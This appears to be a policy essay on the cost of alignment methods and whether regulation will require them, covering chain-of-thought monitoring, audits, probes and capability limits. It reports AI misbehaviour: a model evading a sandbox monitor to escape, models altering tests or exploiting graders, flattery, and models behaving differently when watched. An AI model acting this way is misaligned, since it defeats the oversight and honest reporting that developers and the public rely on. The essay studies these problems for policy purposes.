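The price of making models write out their reasoning is probably rising. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a math problem models could solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A developer that made Astra write out every step would often be paying for text the model did not need.

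AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also gives some idea of what developers lose when they can't read a model's reasoning. In its weakest simulated sandbox, the monitor could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

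Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish some measurements of how readable their models' reasoning is. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's own safety body, advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", but only "all else equal". The advice therefore doesn't cover cases where a less readable model is a better product. OpenAI released Astra despite reporting "a substantial decrease" in its monitorability compared with earlier models.

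### Not rewarding a model for pleasing its grader

After a model has learned from text, developers train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The grader may be a program, another model or a person, and any of them can be fooled. For example, a model asked to fix software might alter the tests so that they pass instead of fixing the bug.

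Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and a trick that fools the grader succeeds 95% of the time. In a simple model of training, each round repeats an approach in proportion to how often it succeeded:

new odds of using the trick = old odds × (0.95 / 0.30)

If the model starts by using the trick in 1% of attempts, it will use it in about half of them after four rounds.

The remedy is to find the tasks that reward tricks and repair or discard them. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. There seems to be no public figure for the cost of fixing them. If a developer had 5,000 environments and each took an engineer two days to check, the work would take about 45 person-years. A company that trains frontier models can afford that, but the checking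 might delay a release.

Developers already do some of this work because customers complain about coding agents that fake their results. But customers sometimes favor bad behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people too much. Its training had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and some early testers had liked the update.

A developer using this method reads the chain of thought to find tricks and repairs the tasks that allowed them, so it will tend to miss tricks that the model doesn't write about. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that repeating this over many training runs could favor models whose reasoning reveals less.

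### Alignment audits before release

In an alignment audit, investigators look for harmful aims or habits that ordinary testing would miss. They might give a model a chance to lie or sabotage its work, or search its training data for the cause of odd behavior. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that graded it, then asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not.

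A thorough audit therefore requires staff, time and access that developers are reluctant to give. Audits have no standard price, but delay alone could be expensive. If a four-week audit delayed a model that would earn $10 billion a year, and the developer never recovered a tenth of the revenue from those four weeks, the loss would be about $77 million.

The real cost should usually be lower, because auditors can work while the developer prepares the release in other ways.

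Some kind of audit is common among the leading developers, which publish alignment tests with their major models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further by placing outside evaluators in the company and giving them about the same access as its own risk staff. But even a well-staffed audit can be misleading, because models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, as AISI found.

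### Interpretability checks

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model as it works. One of the simplest tools is a probe, which learns to recognize a pattern, such as the one that tends to appear when the model is lying. It multiplies each internal number x by a weight w and adds up the results:

warning score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A probe that uses 10,000 of a model's internal numbers takes about 20,000 arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word. A model that uses 100 billion parameters takes about 200 billion operations to produce that text, so the probe adds about one ten-millionth to the computation.

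Running a probe therefore costs almost nothing. The expense comes from the research needed to find patterns that mean what researchers think they mean, and from investigating false alarms. Anthropic used interpretability in its 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these signs, the model sometimes behaved worse. The finding is useful, but such checks are not yet reliable enough to decide whether a model is safe. AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

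### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

The most expensive method is to hold back capability until other safeguards catch up. This gives developers time to align a model but does not align it by itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the limit should be or how a company would pass.

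In a separate post in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as one way to measure capability. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (pretraining), before reinforcement learning. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually came next, then over N pieces:

pretraining loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

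perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki's post on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The clearest is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. These OpenAI models show the problem, with capability scores from 凤凰网科技 and from Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*:

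| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models.

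His other objection is that companies could easily cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. A subtler trick would be to make the model with a perplexity of 4 give one correct piece of text in every hundred a probability of only one in a million, which would raise its perplexity to about 4.5. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch the crude versions, and they support the proposal despite this and other weaknesses.

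The loss in capability is the only part anyone has estimated. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a combined benchmark rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If leading developers' models followed the same pattern, a limit would reduce their gains by about 6 points in the first year, or roughly half a year's progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, since companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if it were the only way left to improve.

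No leading developer follows a lasting limit of this kind. OpenAI says it did pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It does not seem to have publicly quantified the effect on its position.

### An argument that rules will leave these methods out

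The pattern in the car rules suggests a short argument about AI:

1. Lawmakers take the content of safety rules from what developers already do.
2. Developers do not generally use costly alignment methods.
3. So safety rules do not require costly alignment methods.

The conclusion is close to true at the moment.

| Method | Use by leading developers | Closest legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Usual until recently, now weakening | The EU code mentions it only as an example |
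| Training that does not reward tricks | Partial | None specific to it |
| Alignment audits | Common, but developers mostly choose the depth | The EU code requires tests for loss of control, normally with outside evaluators |
| Interpretability checks | Some | None specific to them |
| Capability limits | None that last | None in force, though a draft bill in Congress would allow them |

The first premise describes California's SB 53 and most of the EU code well. The British government is taking the same approach more openly. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hopes to help the industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards.

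One exception is the EU code, whose outside testing and reporting deadlines went beyond what developers routinely accepted. Lawmakers can also borrow from what developers propose rather than what they already do. OpenAI, for example, has asked for limits on capability that no company observes. If Congress adopted them, they would force a large change even though they came from the industry.

The second premise depends on what "costly" means. If it means expensive in dollars, the premise is false, because developers already spend a lot on audits and on repairing training tasks. If it means more than developers are willing to pay, the premise is true by definition, and the argument reduces to the claim that rules based on existing practice don't require anything beyond it. It is more useful to ask why developers aren't willing to spend more, and whether that limit is changing.

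A requirement that AI models reason in readable language is becoming harder to meet. In early 2025, nearly every leading reasoning model wrote out its thinking in fairly plain language because that was how it solved hard problems. A law requiring this would have codified existing practice and cost developers almost nothing. By late 2026, the same law might have forced OpenAI to redesign or withhold its flagship model.

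Car safety rules became cheaper while NHTSA waited because adoption kept rising, but waiting has probably made the AI rule more expensive. AISI warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to get harder, and by December some of the properties that oversight relies on were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

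The EU code probably doesn't prevent this. It lists ways of making a chain of thought transparent as examples of emerging safety measures, and a company may choose others. The AI Office could argue that a model with unreadable reasoning needs an equally good safeguard, and in some cases there may not be one. If that argument succeeded, readable reasoning would in practice be required in those cases.

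### Whether a rule needs an agreed test

One defense of the current laws is that a regulator cannot require something nobody knows how to measure. NHTSA had this problem with understeer, which its stability control standard covers without a driving test. Alignment is harder to measure. Davies and Bearman identify three ways in which a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what it computes, and no single test catches all three. Developers also use different tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare their results.

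*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a partial test of whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer. Google DeepMind already reports a readability score of this kind. But such a score would make a poor legal minimum, because a developer could train its model to write tidy explanations that pass the test and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The Frontier Model Forum advises against this kind of training.

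Regulating how developers build a model would be safer than regulating how its reasoning looks. A law could forbid developers to reward or penalize the content of the reasoning text, and auditors could check the training code. The law could also limit how much computation a model does between pieces of written text. A 100-layer model that runs through its layers four times before writing each word can perform roughly 400 hidden steps in a row, instead of 100. The safety group Redwood Research wants companies to report facts like these about their designs, with outside verification.

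Such rules would tie developers to today's designs even if someone found a better way to monitor models, which is the fault that parts suppliers saw in the stability control standard. A ban on training the reasoning text would also block any safety benefit from supervising it. Although there is no good test for honest reasoning, lawmakers can still set a rule, and they should base it on something that an inspector can check.

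### Whether disclosure makes companies spend more

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measures of how well others can monitor their models. This would take little extra work, since each measure is already reported by at least one leading developer, though none reports all five. They hope a company would be embarrassed to publish a declining score, and would be more willing to make sacrifices to keep its models' reasoning readable if it could see its competitors doing the same.

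GPT-6 Astra was a fair test of the first hope. OpenAI disclosed the decline, then released the model despite criticism from journalists and a US senator. Davies and Bearman concede that reputation alone may not be enough. The criticism may have had a slower effect, because less than three months later OpenAI proposed that the first shared safety check cover monitoring. But it had other reasons for that proposal, including the Hugging Face hack.

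Disclosure would probably work better for audits than for methods whose failure would mostly hurt people who never read the reports. A buyer or an insurer can understand that one company let outsiders examine its model for a month and another did not. Public scores may also lead companies to improve the score instead of the model.

### Sharing the cost through a common rule

The best reason to expect costlier rules is that a method costs each developer less when its competitors must use it too. Suppose a method would cost each of two developers $100 million a year, and a developer that used it alone would also lose $300 million in sales to its competitor. Without the method, accidents that damage trust in AI cost each developer an expected $150 million a year. The method removes half of that risk if one developer uses it and all of it if both do.

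| Who uses the method | Result for A, per year | Result for B, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −$150 million | −$150 million |
| Only A | −$475 million | +$225 million |
| Both | −$100 million | −$100 million |

Each company does better by skipping the method, whatever the other does, so neither uses it. Both would be $50 million better off if a law required it. OpenAI argues for shared limits in a similar way, saying that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

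A common rule removes the $300 million penalty but not the $100 million cost. If accidents cost each company only $50 million a year, both would prefer no rule, even though people outside the companies might badly need one. The penalty also returns if a third developer operates where the law doesn't apply.

This helps explain why developers can sincerely ask for a rule that they don't follow voluntarily. It also gives lawmakers a way to tell which methods need a law. A law adds little if a company would use a method even when its competitors did not, but it could change a great deal if the company would use the method only when everyone else did. In that case, developers might support the law.

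### Which car rule alignment resembles

Buyers want a good deal of alignment. A model that follows instructions and doesn't fake its results is more useful, so developers will pay for that much without a law, as carmakers did for stability control. Protection against a rare catastrophe is different because most of the people it would save are not customers. A law is needed when:

benefit to the developer < cost of the method < benefit to everyone, including the developer

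Suppose a method costs $50 million a year and makes a model worth $30 million more to its buyers. It also cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, which prevents an average of $100 million in damage a year. If the developer could pay for only 5% of the damage before going bankrupt, its share of that benefit is $5 million. The developer gains $35 million from a method that costs $50 million, so it won't use the method, although the total benefit is $130 million.

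Among car technologies, automatic emergency braking is the closest parallel to AI alignment. Carmakers voluntarily put it in about 90% of new vehicles, but many systems were much better at avoiding the vehicle in front than at protecting pedestrians in the dark, who aren't the carmakers' customers. AI companies may likewise make models that behave very well in ordinary use, while the companies neglect the unlikely failures that would do the most harm to people other than their customers. Vehicle-to-vehicle radio is a weaker parallel because it only works if other cars have it too, whereas one developer's alignment work protects people even if no other developer does any.

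But NHTSA could test braking on a track, and it had an inexpensive Toyota that nearly passed. No AI model provides comparable evidence that a developer can prevent rare, catastrophic behavior at a reasonable cost. In that respect, the harder alignment methods are more like the unreliable truck anti-lock brakes of 1975, which NHTSA could not require again until it had evidence from brakes in use. Regulators could start collecting such evidence on reasoning monitors now by having developers run the monitors on agents they use internally and report what the monitors missed. That would also test OpenAI's belief that a monitor would have stopped the Hugging Face attack.
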